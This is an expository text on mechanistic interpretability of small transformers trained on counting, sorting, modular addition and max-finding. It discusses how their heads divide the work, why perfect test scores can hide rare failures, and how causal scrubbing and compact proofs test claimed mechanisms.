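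Attention isn't naturally suited to this task. Five b's usually draw more attention than one, but they must add the same amount to the count. According to Eric Enouen's analysis, *Bau Lab May Mech Interp Puzzle*, the model solves the problem in four different ways, each for its own group of symbols and with its own head in the second layer:

| Symbols | What the second-layer head responds to |
|---|---|
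| b | the symbol itself |
| f | the symbol itself |
| a, d, g, h | traces that the first layer left in later symbols |
| c, e, i, j | a change in the answer token's query |

The model handles b with a simple switch. In the first layer, no other symbol attends to b, and b attends only to itself or the start token, so its vector remains distinctive. A head in the second layer then puts all its attention on b if the sequence contains one, and on the start token otherwise. The number of b's makes no difference, because a single b is enough to draw all the attention. When b is present, the difference between the head's OV outputs for b and for the start token raises the count by one.

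The symbol f works similarly, except that it also picks up some information from other symbols in the first layer. When there is no f, its head attends to d, g or h instead of the start token. Enouen does not specify in the summary where this head attends if a sequence contains none of the four.

Each of the four first-layer heads detects one of the symbols a, d, g and h. Once that symbol has appeared, every later symbol except b and f attends to it, and the head adds a trace of it to the later symbol's vector. The last symbol other than b or f therefore carries traces of whichever of the four symbols have appeared. The second-layer head reads the traces from that position and raises the count accordingly. Accuracy was 100 percent when Enouen forced the second-layer head to read only that position, but 0.2 percent when he forced it to read only the first position without a b or f.

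The symbols c, e, i and j work by subtraction. By default, the query of the answer token strongly matches the start token, which biases the answer towards low counts. Each head in the first layer detects one of these symbols and adds a vector to the answer token that points almost exactly opposite to this query. Each additional symbol therefore weakens the match and reduces the start token's downward effect on the count. The match score falls from 19.2 with none of the symbols to 11.6, 8.9, 6.3 and 3.6 with one, two, three and four. The first drop is much larger than the rest, yet Enouen reports that each symbol raises the count by about one. The softmax may explain this, since when a head gives the start token nearly all its attention, the score can fall considerably before the attention changes much.

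Enouen's main evidence for the four groups is an ablation test in which he replaced the output of each second-layer head with an average. Accuracy dropped to 0 percent on sequences containing symbols from the head's group, and the predicted count fell by roughly the number of different symbols from that group. Accuracy stayed at 100 percent on all other sequences. The average probably came from sequences without the group's symbols. More than half of random sequences contain a b, for instance, so an average over all random sequences would resemble the output for "b present" and mostly disturb sequences without a b.

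The account comes from one analyst, but the ablation results are hard to explain if the heads share the computation. In the sorting model, by contrast, removing the copy-suppression head did not reduce accuracy.

Enouen calls the result a "clean four-way partition" with "zero redundancy." Each mechanism has a short description and counts its own symbols exactly, and the four counts add up to the answer. Yet all ten symbols play the same role in the task. Swapping every b with every c would leave the correct count unchanged, but the model would detect the symbols in completely different ways. A rule that was the same for all inputs would not depend on the symbols' names, just as a clean QK table for sorting depends only on the difference between two numbers.

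The number of heads may explain the division. Each of the four heads in the first layer can detect one symbol for later symbols and another for the answer token. This covers eight symbols, so the remaining two, b and f, must be handled another way. If this is right, a model with five heads in the first layer could handle b and f like the other symbols. Nobody appears to have tested this.

### Adding on a clock or a pizza

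The counting model divides the symbols among its mechanisms. A network can also run several versions of an algorithm on every input and combine their answers. Zhong, Liu and colleagues found this in modular addition in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023). They trained transformers to add modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and some with constant attention, which gives every token the same weight.

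In both kinds of network, the embedding often places the numbers around circles, like the waves that Nanda and colleagues described. The networks then seem to use the circles differently. In the Clock algorithm, the network adds the angles of the two inputs, much as one adds hours on a clock face. This requires it to multiply parts of the two embeddings. In the Pizza algorithm, the network takes the point halfway between the inputs and works out which slice of the disc it lies in. For a circle of frequency $k$, with $w_k = 2\pi k/59$, the logits for a possible answer $c$ are

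$$\text{Clock: } \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big), \qquad \text{Pizza: } \big|\cos\big(w_k(a-b)/2\big)\big|\,\cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big).$$

The extra factor in the Pizza formula depends on the distance between the inputs. If they lie on opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is near the centre, where all the slices meet, and the logits are close to zero.

When Zhong and colleagues kept one circle at a time in a network with constant attention, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99 percent of the variation in the logits and the Clock formula for about 75 percent.

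Such a network needs several circles because each one works poorly for some inputs. This network's three main circles have frequencies 17, 3 and 44. For inputs that differ by 26, the extra factor is about 0.03 on the first circle, 0.53 on the second and 0.34 on the third. The first circle is almost useless for these inputs, but the other two can still identify the answer. With a single circle, the network got 32.8 percent of all sums right. With three, it got 91.4 percent, and the complete network got 100 percent.

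*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) similarly describes an addition circuit in the language model Llama-3.1-8B as parallel computations that are each ambiguous but together point to a definite answer. In the counting model, by contrast, each part gives a definite count for its own symbols.

To find out what determines which algorithm a network learns, Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention continuously between constant and ordinary. Weak attention produced networks that behaved like Pizza, and strong attention produced networks that behaved like Clock. Wider networks needed stronger attention to switch to Clock. At intermediate strengths, they saw signs of hybrids, which could use some circles for one algorithm and some for the other. In *Understanding Counting in Small Transformers*, Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2024) likewise found two mechanisms for counting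 how often each item occurs in a sequence, and the network's design affected which of them it could implement.

The training history also resembles that of Qi and Zhong's sorting model. In a network with ordinary attention, a Pizza-like pattern appeared early and then gradually disappeared, although the attend-and-copy pattern in the mixed sorting model never disappeared completely.

Zhong and colleagues kept only runs that reached 100 percent accuracy on sums not used in training, so test accuracy could not have distinguished these networks. Only 34 percent of the one-layer transformers they kept had embeddings that formed clean circles. Among transformers with two to four layers, the share was between 6 and 12 percent. In the others, the numbers lay along lines or more complicated curves. The researchers left a detailed analysis of those networks for later, so they did not identify the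 algorithm that most of the networks used.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute that Clock and Pizza are separate algorithms. For *On the geometry and topology of representations*, they trained 703 networks of each of four designs, including the two used by Zhong and colleagues. They also examined Zhong and colleagues' published Clock network. The groups of neurons they analysed formed the same disc on the way into its MLP layer as in a Pizza network, which suggests that it too adds points instead of angles. They conclude that the Clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in training.

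Their own measurements leave open the possibility that the networks may share a first step but differ in how they use it. They compared networks with ordinary attention to networks with constant attention, using a measure of distance between distributions that is zero when the two are identical. For the inputs to which neurons respond most strongly, the distance was only about 0.02 to 0.03. But they found a distance of 0.775, which they label a very strong difference, for one of the two measures that Zhong and colleagues had designed to tell Clock from Pizza. Neither of those measures separates the two designs in every case, however.

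The disagreement is partly about how much detail an algorithm's description should include. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, treat Clock and Pizza as two implementations of one abstract procedure, which narrows down the answer with a few frequencies and combines the results. They compare this to a standard search algorithm that programmers can write with different data structures. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, similarly distinguish an algorithm from the circuit that carries it out. They changed only how training distributed its corrections among the neurons, and got the same wave-based addition from networks that effectively used about 154 or 254 of the 256 neurons in a layer.

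By this standard, the counting model has one algorithm, which adds one for every symbol present, and four ways of detecting a symbol. The abstract rule is enough to predict the intact model's answers, but predicting which sequences the model will get wrong after a particular head is ablated requires knowing the four detection methods. Qi and Zhong's mixed sorting model can't be described as neatly at either level, because its outputs do not always follow the sorting rule and nobody has worked out exactly how its two methods combine.

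## What a perfect test score establishes

The bidirectional model of Qi and Zhong, which sorts lists of one to ten digits, made no mistakes on its first 4,000 random lists or on 4,000 harder ones with many repeats. The two researchers then generated a million more lists with the recipe for harder ones, and the model sorted two of them wrongly:

| Input | Correct output | Model's output |
|---|---|---|
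| 9, 0, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 0, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 0, 5, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 |
| 9, 9, 9, 9, 8, 9, 9, 9, 9, 8 | 8, 8, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 8, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 |

The errors were there during the first tests too, but 8,000 lists were too few to find them.

### Why these two lists are hard

Both errors are in second place. Qi and Zhong do not explain them, but the positional formula they found in this model allows a reconstruction. For second place, the formula gives these ideal scores:

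| Numbers in the list | 0 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 0 and seven 9s | 0 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4 | **4.5** |
| Two 8s and eight 9s | 0 | 7.5 | 10.5 | **12** | 11.5 |

The correct answer scores highest in both rows, but only by half a unit. The trained weights follow the formula only roughly, so small errors in them can change which answer scores highest.

However, a lead of half a unit is common. It is the smallest lead the formula gives, and every correct answer in a list without repeats has exactly this lead. The failing lists probably fail because they contain many copies of one number, which multiply any error in that number's row of the OV table. Each 9 in a list, for example, adds the same row. If that row wrongly favours an output by 0.1, eight copies favour it by 0.8, which is more than the lead. Unrelated errors of 0.1 in ten different rows would typically add up to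 only about 0.3, because some of them cancel.

The 5 is harder to account for, because its ideal score is two units below that of 9. On this list the score should rise by 0.5 with each step from 0 to 9, because the 0 in the list lowers it by 1 per step and attention to the start token raises it by 1.5. If the start token's contribution were a third too low, all ten outputs would have the same score, and small irregularities could then make any digit the output, even one not in the list. On the list with two 8s, the start token's contribution would have to be too high instead, above 2, for 9 to score highest.

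This might be because the second position of the input, where the model computes its output for second place, holds a 0 in one list and a 9 in the other. Both wrong answers err toward the digit at that position. The direct path from this digit to the output could cause that, though two cases are too few to tell. The recipe for harder lists should also produce a few other orderings of both lists in every million it generates. The model evidently sorted those correctly, so the order of the input seems to matter.

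Qi and Zhong thought that training on more lists with exactly two different numbers would probably remove the errors, but they don't report testing this.

### Errors in models that researchers understand

The positional formula sorts every list correctly, so these errors come from the difference between the formula and the weights. A model can therefore give wrong answers even when we know its algorithm.

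Addition is another example. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023) explains how a small transformer adds integers and describes a rare kind of sum that the model handles badly. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) reports that early models failed on long chains of carries and borrows. In 55,555 + 44,445, for instance, a carry from the last column passes through all the others. This happens in only about one in 22,000 random five-digit sums, because each of the other four columns must add up to exactly 9. The researchers added more of the difficult cases to the training data, and many of the 46 models they trained exceeded 99.999 percent accuracy.

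Even models built to be readable can fail in this way. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026) studies transformers with parts so restricted that researchers can convert a trained model into Python code. One of these programs labels each item in a list with the number of times it occurs. It scored 100 percent on a random sample of test lists, but it labels each item in a list of seven 4s with a 6. The code counts the 4s correctly, but it cannot output a 7 because no training example needed one and the program has no such label.

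Another program ranks the numbers in a list by how often they occur. For 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4 the answer should be 4, 3, 1, but the program repeats the 4 in second place. It counts the four 4s correctly, and the error comes from how it uses that count. Without the count, 3 scores 15.9 and 4 scores 15.8. The count lowers the score of 3 by 8.6 and that of 4 by only 1.4, so the program outputs 4. Lee and colleagues traced this error through the code, but the program has over 2,000 lines and they did not recover its full ranking algorithm.

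### What 4,000 correct lists rule out

A perfect score still limits how often a model can fail. If the model gets a share $p$ of all lists wrong, then $n$ random lists contain no failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. The largest failure rate that would still give a perfect score 5 percent of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 95 percent confidence, the true rate is below this value. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who report a series of operations without a complication. For 4,000 correctly sorted lists it gives a limit of 0.075 percent, or one failure in about 1,300 lists.

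The more familiar error bar, which relies on the central limit theorem, is useless for a perfect score. Its half-width is $1.96\sqrt{\hat\theta(1-\hat\theta)/n}$, where $\hat\theta$ is the measured accuracy and $n$ is the number of answers. This is zero whenever every answer is right, even if there are only a few answers. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) criticizes the formula for "incorrectly suggesting certainty" in such cases.

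The bidirectional model failed on harder lists far too rarely for a test of 4,000 lists to detect. It failed on two lists in a million, and at that rate 4,000 lists would produce 0.008 failures on average, so a researcher would have to run the test about 125 times to expect one. The rate is uncertain even after a million lists, because two observed failures are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.24 to 7.2 per million. A model with a true rate of two per million would make no errors on a million lists about 14 percent of the time.

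The limit of $3/n$ applies only to lists from the same source as the test lists, and it assumes that the researchers did not use the test to choose the model. Lee and colleagues trained 240 models for each of their tasks in a first round. If 240 sorting models each had a true failure rate of 0.075 percent and were each tested on 4,000 lists, about 12 would get a perfect score by luck. Reporting only one of those 12 with the usual limit would be misleading.

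The $n$ in the formula is the number of lists tested. A test of 4,000 ten-number lists checks 40,000 outputs, but these are not 40,000 independent trials, because errors may cluster in the same lists. Clustering also determines how far token accuracy and list accuracy differ. If errors are independent, a token accuracy of 99 percent on ten-number lists gives a list accuracy of about 90 percent. If the same number of errors fill every position in one list out of a hundred, list accuracy is also 99 percent. Lee and colleagues found very different gaps in their programs. The program for ranking by frequency got 82.89 percent of tokens right but only 16.45 percent of whole answers, while the program for a counting task got 98.41 percent of tokens and 97.45 percent of whole answers right.

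Measuring a small failure rate takes even more lists than putting an upper bound on it, because the test has to produce several failures. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, note that the number of samples needed for a given relative precision is inversely proportional to the failure rate. At one failure in 100,000, direct measurement can take hundreds of thousands of samples.

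Importance sampling takes less compute. It tests mostly inputs the model is likely to get wrong, then corrects for how rare they are. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares importance sampling methods with extrapolation from a model's typical logits. Both did better than plain random sampling on small language models, and importance sampling did best.

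For sorting, a researcher could test only lists with exactly two different numbers. These make up about one in 217,000 random lists of ten digits. If the model failed on one in a hundred of them, that would cause about one failure per 22 million random lists. A test of 4,000 two-number lists would find about 40 such failures, while one of 4,000 random lists would almost certainly find none. Choosing which lists to test requires knowledge like the reconstruction above, and the test would miss failures on other lists.

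### Testing every input

When the number of possible inputs is small, researchers can test all of them and don't need to estimate a failure rate. Qi and Zhong came close to this. Their model for lists without repeats correctly sorted all 3,003 possible sets of ten numbers.

The model had probably seen every set in training, since about 5,000 batches of 1,024 lists average some 1,700 lists per set. The perfect score is therefore weak evidence of how the model would handle sets it hadn't seen, though there are probably none within its input range.

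The test covered the sets but not every order of their numbers. Each set has about 3.6 million orders, which makes 10.9 billion possible inputs. Extending the result to all of them relies on the finding that a number's position in the unsorted list hardly affects attention. That finding is good evidence, but even a slight effect could matter where the margin is small.

Lee and colleagues chose tasks small enough to test every possible input. Their sorting task uses lists of one to six numbers from 0 to 4, with repeats allowed, which gives 19,530 possible inputs. A program from their first round of training scored 100 percent on sampled lists, yet they found a list that it sorts wrongly. They then trained five models from different random starting points on data with better coverage, and only one sorted every possible list.

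They did the same for counting how often each item occurs. With six symbols and lists of up to seven items, there are 335,922 inputs. One model got 42 of them wrong, and all 42 contained a symbol that occurred six or seven times. A test of 2,000 inputs drawn uniformly at random would have about a 78 percent chance of missing all 42 errors. After the researchers added more lists with large counts to the training data, all five retrained models answered every input correctly.

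The number of inputs soon gets too large to test them all. The standard model of Urdshals and Urdshals has 12.8 billion possible input sets. If a million lists could be tested per second, testing one order of each set would take three and a half hours, and testing every order would take almost 1,500 years.

Researchers can sometimes avoid running every input by deriving a guarantee from the weights. Lee and colleagues translated their programs into logical constraints and had a solver search for an input that breaks the rule. On one task, the solver took about 100 minutes for inputs of length seven and did not finish within eight hours for length eight, so they went back to running every input of that length.

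The 150,000 lists that Urdshals and Urdshals used for training cover at most about 0.001 percent of the possible sets. Memorizing them would not help with new lists, and the researchers checked that no list appeared in both the training and the validation data. Good performance on new lists is therefore strong evidence that the model learned something general. The model may still fail on a few of the remaining sets, and we can't tell how rare such failures must be without knowing how many lists the reported 100 percent is based on.

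### Rare inputs behind a good average

Random tests cover common lists well but rare ones poorly. Urdshals and Urdshals divided the standard model's QK tables into regions that show this difference. The last column below, derived from their figures, gives each region's share of the total loss.

| Region | Share of predictions | Average loss | Share of total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, next to the diagonal | 3.3% | 0.039 | 3.5% |
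| 3, next to the diagonal | 28.0% | 0.037 | 28.0% |
| 6, next to the diagonal | 10.7% | 0.022 | 6.4% |
| 7, next to the diagonal | 27.0% | 0.031 | 22.6% |
| 9, next to the diagonal | 30.1% | 0.033 | 26.8% |
| 2, further out | 0.25% | 0.58 | 3.9% |
| 5, further out | 0.24% | 0.30 | 1.9% |
| 8, further out | 0.41% | 0.62 | 6.9% |

Region 4 is missing because the training lists never use it. The shares leave out the first number of each list.

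The average loss over all these predictions is 0.037. In the three regions further out, it is 0.52, about sixteen times as high as in the other five. If the model did as well there as elsewhere, the overall average would only fall to 0.033, so someone watching the overall loss during training would hardly notice whether the model had learned these regions.

A low average loss also sets only an upper limit on the error rate. When an output is wrong, some other number is at least as probable as the correct one, so the correct number has a probability of at most one half and the loss is at least $\ln 2$, or 0.69. An average loss of 0.037 therefore allows up to about 5 percent of outputs to be wrong. Even the bidirectional model's loss of 0.0003 would allow one wrong output in about 2,300. Both models made far fewer errors than these limits allow, but only checking their outputs could show this.

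Each region still covers many different inputs. A test of 4,000 random lists would include about 320 predictions from the three rare regions, but only about two gaps of 30 or more. The widest possible gap is 42, since eight other gaps of at least 1 must fit between 0 and 50. Only nine of the 12.8 billion sets contain a gap that wide, so a random test of this size would almost certainly miss them, but anyone who knows that the head has trouble with wide gaps can write down all nine.

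These rare lists matter little as long as they stay rare. Wu and Hilton study rare failures partly because a change in the inputs can make them much more common. In *Shattered Compositionality* (2026), a transformer learned to sort four numbers drawn evenly from 0 to 9,999 and reached perfect accuracy on such lists. Throughout training, however, its accuracy stayed below 10 percent on lists containing one number each of one, two, three and four digits. About one random list in 57,000 has this form, so 4,000 random lists would contain 0.07 of them on average. The model also did poorly on four-digit numbers that differ only in their last digit, a pattern found in about one random list in a billion.

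Changing the length of the lists alone changes which inputs are rare. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) points out that numbers close together are rare at the training length but common in longer lists. In shorter lists, wide gaps become common. In lists of three numbers from 0 to 50, about 7 percent of gaps are 30 or more, compared with 0.005 percent in the ten-number lists on which the standard model trained.

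## Testing a claimed mechanism in a noisy model

Researchers who know how a model works can look for failures where they are most likely, such as in lists with very wide gaps. This only helps if the model uses the mechanism they have in mind, and noise makes that hard to check. Anything a rule doesn't explain looks like noise, including structure that nobody has found yet.

The waves in Nanda and colleagues' addition model and the off-diagonal entries in McDougall's OV table are two examples. Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues describe a less obvious one in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small attention-only transformers to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. In the model they studied most closely, they removed the strongest patterns from each of the four matrices that make up the QK table. The remaining entries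 were almost normally distributed, as random noise would be.

They then multiplied these leftovers together and found that the largest difference between two entries in the same row was 1.85. When they filled the four matrices with random values of the same typical size, the largest difference was about 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.13. The real leftovers therefore had some structure, and their errors tended to be larger for larger numbers. Gross and colleagues suggest that the gap between the maximum and the next number down is usually wider when the maximum is large, so an error there does less harm. If so, the noise is larger where the margins are wider, much as in sorting models.

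### Replacing the tables with ideal ones

The most direct test of a rule is to build tables that follow it exactly, put them into the model and see what changes. For a sorting model, one could shift each row of the QK table to a common level and then average the scores along each line parallel to the diagonal. In the new table, all pairs of numbers with the same difference have the same score. The same averaging gives an ideal OV table. The rest of the model stays the same.

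The useful comparisons are of losses and of the margins of individual predictions. Comparing accuracy would reveal very little, because if a model sorts every list correctly, any correct sorting rule gives the same answers, even one that has nothing to do with the model. Lists that the original model gets wrong are especially informative, because a correct rule alone does not predict those errors.

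It also helps to replace one table at a time. In the earlier invented example, a head put 0.45 of its attention on the correct number $y$ and 0.50 on a larger number $z$, and side effects in the OV table kept the answer right. Suppose an ideal QK table would instead give $y$ 95 percent of the attention and $z$ 5 percent:

| QK table | OV table | Margin | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | 1.9 | right |
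| Ideal | Trained | 11.05 | right |
| Trained | Pure copying | −0.5 | wrong |
| Ideal | Pure copying | 9.0 | right |

Replacing both tables gives the right answer and raises the margin from 1.9 to 9.0, so the rule seems to pass. But replacing only the OV table shows that the trained model depends on entries the rule leaves out. The larger margin is also a reason for caution, because a simplified model that does better than the original differs from it just as much as one that does worse.

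To separate random scatter from structure the rule misses, researchers can also subtract the ideal table from the trained one, shuffle the differences among entries equally far from the diagonal, and add them back to the ideal table. If the model's loss is much higher with the shuffled differences than with the original ones, the original arrangement matters and the rule is incomplete.

### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

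A simplified model can match the original on ordinary inputs and differ from it on unusual ones. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers on strings of brackets of 20 types, nested up to ten levels deep. To predict a closing bracket, the model has to find the most recent unclosed bracket.

They simplified the queries and keys of the second attention layer by keeping only the strongest patterns. With as few as four dimensions left, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket structures it had seen in training. On new structures, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model's predictions differed considerably from the original's. The simplified vectors kept coarse features, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, but lost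 finer ones that the model needed for unfamiliar strings.

In a different simplification, Friedman and colleagues gave all the attention to the highest-scoring token. The simplified model matched the original everywhere except on strings with deeper nesting than in training. There it erred in the other direction, doing slightly better than the original, which got about 75 percent of its predictions right.

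The researchers found similar gaps in four-layer models trained only on Java to predict the next character of code. When they simplified one head that seemed to copy words from earlier in the code, the model's predictions within repeated words matched the original model's 75 percent of the time on Java and as little as 61 percent of the time on other languages.

An idealized QK table would probably make the model seem better at sorting than it is. In the standard model of Urdshals and Urdshals, the scores far from the diagonal are nearly flat or slope the wrong way. Averaging along diagonals would preserve some of this pattern, but a rule with the same slope everywhere would remove it. The idealized model would then correctly sort lists with very wide gaps between numbers, which the real model may get wrong, and a test on random lists would barely reveal the difference. Friedman and colleagues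 expect that fitting a simplification to unusual inputs as well would, in some cases, bring it closer to the original model. The simplification could still miss weak features, because a pattern can matter for rare inputs while accounting for little of the overall variation.

### Swapping activations

Setting the noise to zero produces a different model. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a test that keeps the noise at its natural size but takes it from other inputs. If a hypothesis is right about what a part of the model computes, one should be able to replace that part's output with its output on any other input that gives the same computed value.

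Redwood Research explains this with a model that reads three numbers. According to the hypothesis, one part checks whether the first number is greater than 3, another checks whether the second is, and a later part checks whether either condition holds. The first part should reach the same result on the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), since 5 and 8 are both greater than 3, so its output on one input can replace its output on the other. The third number should make no difference, so any value computed only from it can be replaced with the corresponding value from a random input.

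The full procedure starts at the model's output and works backwards. For each part that has a meaning under the hypothesis, it draws a random input on which that part should have the same value, then does the same for the parts that feed into it. For parts that are unimportant under the hypothesis, it draws any random input. Repeating this many times gives an average loss for the "scrubbed" model, which should be close to the original loss if the hypothesis is good.

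In a sorting model, one hypothesis might be that a head's output carries only the next larger number in the list. That number is 5 both for 3 in the list 8, 3, 5 and for 1 in the list 9, 5, 1. Swapping the head's output between these lists replaces a little stray attention to 8 with a little to 9. If such swaps hardly change the loss, the stray attention doesn't matter much on average.

If the loss rises, the head's output must carry something else that the model uses. It might, for instance, contain a correction that stops the model from repeating the current number, which differs between the two lists. Qi and Zhong's model for numbers from 0 to 14 would be good for testing this because it sorts correctly even where the current number draws more attention than the answer. Swapping outputs only between lists with the same current number would help show whether the head is responsible.

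Redwood Research prefers swapping to the usual ways of ablating a part, which replace its output with zeros or with its average. Both replacements can give later parts inputs they never normally receive, and both remove variation that the model may rely on. Urdshals and Urdshals replaced the copy-suppression head's output with its average, so the small rise in loss could come from losing information about the list or from the unusual constant output. Taking the head's output from another list would test specifically whether the information matters.

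The method can show that a plausible explanation is incomplete. Redwood Research applied it to attention heads that continue repeated sequences in a two-layer language model. After "A B" and a later "A", these heads predict "B". According to *Causal Scrubbing, 2022*, a set of notes on the work, the first hypothesis accounted for only 35 percent of the model's performance. After the researchers revised it, for example by letting the attention pattern compare three consecutive tokens instead of one, it accounted for 86 percent.

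Passing the test does not prove a hypothesis correct, as Redwood Research acknowledges. The test only checks whether inputs that are equivalent under the hypothesis are also equivalent for the model. A vague hypothesis allows few swaps, so it passes easily. If every detail of the input matters under the hypothesis, no swaps are allowed and it cannot fail. The result is also an average, so a mistake about rare lists has little effect on it.

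### When several explanations pass

Several explanations of the same network can pass even very strict tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to test every candidate explanation. One network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

A network can compute XOR from simpler steps in more than one way. It can check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true, or it can check whether only the first is true, check whether only the second is, and accept either case. Both methods give the same answers but use different intermediate results, so at most one should describe what a particular set of neurons represents.

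The researchers tested candidate algorithms by swapping internal values between inputs, much as in causal scrubbing. They ran the network on two inputs, moved the activations that supposedly represent an intermediate result from one run to the other, and compared the network's output with the algorithm's output after the same swap. They tried only two algorithms for the XOR network. Both passed perfectly, and each passed at several places in the network.

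Méloux and colleagues then worked in the other direction, first looking for parts of the network that compute XOR on their own and then trying to interpret the neurons in those parts. Many different parts reproduced the network's answers without error, and each had several interpretations consistent with its neurons' activations. Neither approach led to a single explanation.

This matters less if the aim is to predict or control a model, since any explanation that does so reliably would be enough. For those who want to know which algorithm a network "really" uses, the researchers discuss stricter criteria and possibly requiring an explanation to pass several kinds of test. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) provides a general theory of when a readable algorithm faithfully simplifies a network, which at least makes the requirements explicit.

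Researchers also disagree about when a successful swap is misleading. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that swapping only selected directions in a model's activations can produce "interpretability illusions" (Friedman and colleagues use the term differently). Wu, Geiger and colleagues responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) that even intuitive and desirable explanations count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition. They attribute the illusions seen in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their method.

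Sorting can provide more evidence about which algorithm a model uses than XOR, which has only four possible inputs. The positional algorithm and attend-and-copy both sort correctly, but they require different attention in almost every row of the QK table and fail on different lists when the weights are imprecise. An XOR network that answers all four inputs correctly makes no errors that could help identify its algorithm.

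### Proving a model's accuracy

A proof can turn an explanation into a guarantee about every possible input. The proofs by Gross and colleagues have two parts. The first shows that a certain program, given the weights of any model of this design, never outputs a number higher than the model's true accuracy. The second is a record of running that program on a particular model. If the program outputs 0.95, the model is right on at least 95 percent of all inputs. The proof's length is roughly the number of operations the program needs.

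At one extreme, a program runs the model on every input and counts the correct answers. The result is exact, but for four numbers from 0 to 63 this means checking about 16.8 million inputs. At the other extreme, a program that always outputs 0 gives a valid but uninformative lower bound on accuracy. Useful proofs are in between, and finding them requires some understanding of the model.

These models have one head and give their answer at the last of the four numbers. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it. The head reliably copies only numbers above about 6. The maximum is smaller than that in only about one list in ten thousand, so the unreliable copying hardly affects accuracy.

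Splitting the model into its QK table, its OV table and the direct path already shortens the proof a great deal. Consider the list 7, 2, 5, 3, and some wrong output $t$. Ignoring positions, let $s_x$ be the score with which the last number, 3, attends to $x$, and define

$$u_x = e^{s_x}\big(\text{OV}[x,7]-\text{OV}[x,t]+D[3,7]-D[3,t]\big),$$

where $D$ is the direct path. The logit of 7 is higher than that of $t$ exactly when the sum of these terms over the list is positive, because the denominator of the softmax does not affect the sign. The sum can be rewritten as

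$$u_7+u_2+u_5+u_3 = \tfrac12\big[(u_7+2u_2+u_3)+(u_7+2u_5+u_3)\big].$$

The two brackets belong to the lists 7, 2, 2, 3 and 7, 5, 5, 3. If the model ranks 7 above $t$ on both of these, it also does so on the original list. The program therefore only has to check lists with at most three different numbers, namely the maximum, the last number and one other. It accounts for positions by assuming the worst order.

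This reduces the work from about 140 trillion operations to 34 million. For longer lists of 20 numbers, running every input would take about $2^{70}$ times as much computation as training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The shorter proof takes less than two minutes and guarantees an average accuracy of 88.4 percent.

A similar argument would work for a sorting model with one head if positions made no difference. Once the current number, the correct next number, a rival output and how many of the list's numbers are smaller than the current one are fixed, every other number in the list adds a separate term to the sum, so the hardest list contains the most harmful numbers. For ten-number lists from 0 to 50, there are at most about 600,000 such cases, compared with 12.8 billion sets of numbers. If the model fails on any list, checking these cases also finds a list on which it fails. The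 argument would not work directly for a model with two heads, because each head has its own softmax denominator and the terms no longer separate.

The tables don't need to be clean, because the program reads their actual entries, including the noise. Gross and colleagues had to replace some of the detail with rules to shorten the proof further.

### What a shorter proof costs

One such rule is that numbers well below the maximum receive little attention, so their OV rows hardly matter. The program then does not need to examine each of these numbers separately. The rule fails when another number in the list is too close to the maximum, and the proof counts such lists as errors, even if the model gets them right. In the most closely studied model, the proof counted about 6.9 percent of all lists as errors for this reason.

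Another rule is that the QK table consists almost entirely of a single pattern. In the same model, the strongest pattern has a strength of about 7,440, and the next strongest has a strength of less than 15. Attention depends almost only on the size of the attended number, so a list of 64 scores can replace most of the information in the 4,096-entry table. The program must still bound how much the rest of the table could change the answers.

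The table below compares some of the 102 proof methods. The third column counts the numbers that a proof's rules leave open and the program must look up in the model. The researchers use this count to measure how little understanding the proof contains.

| Proof method | Operations | Numbers left open | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 140 trillion | 1 billion | 99.9% |
| Check lists with up to three different numbers | 34 million | 16,000 | 95.3% |
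| Ignore numbers well below the maximum | 2 million | 8,000 | 70.2% |
| Also use one QK pattern, with a careful error limit | 4 million | 4,000 | 67.5% |
| Also use one QK pattern, with a cheap error limit | 2 million | 4,000 | 31.6% |

The accuracies are averages over the 151 models, and the other figures are rounded to powers of two. At this small size, the careful error limit takes more computation than using the whole QK table, but the computation it needs grows more slowly with vocabulary size.

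Across all the methods, proofs that use more understanding of the model give weaker guarantees, because understanding allows more compression and compression loses detail. Within one type of proof, however, models whose QK tables come closer to a single pattern get better guarantees. A rule that describes the model more faithfully therefore gives a tighter bound for the same amount of work.

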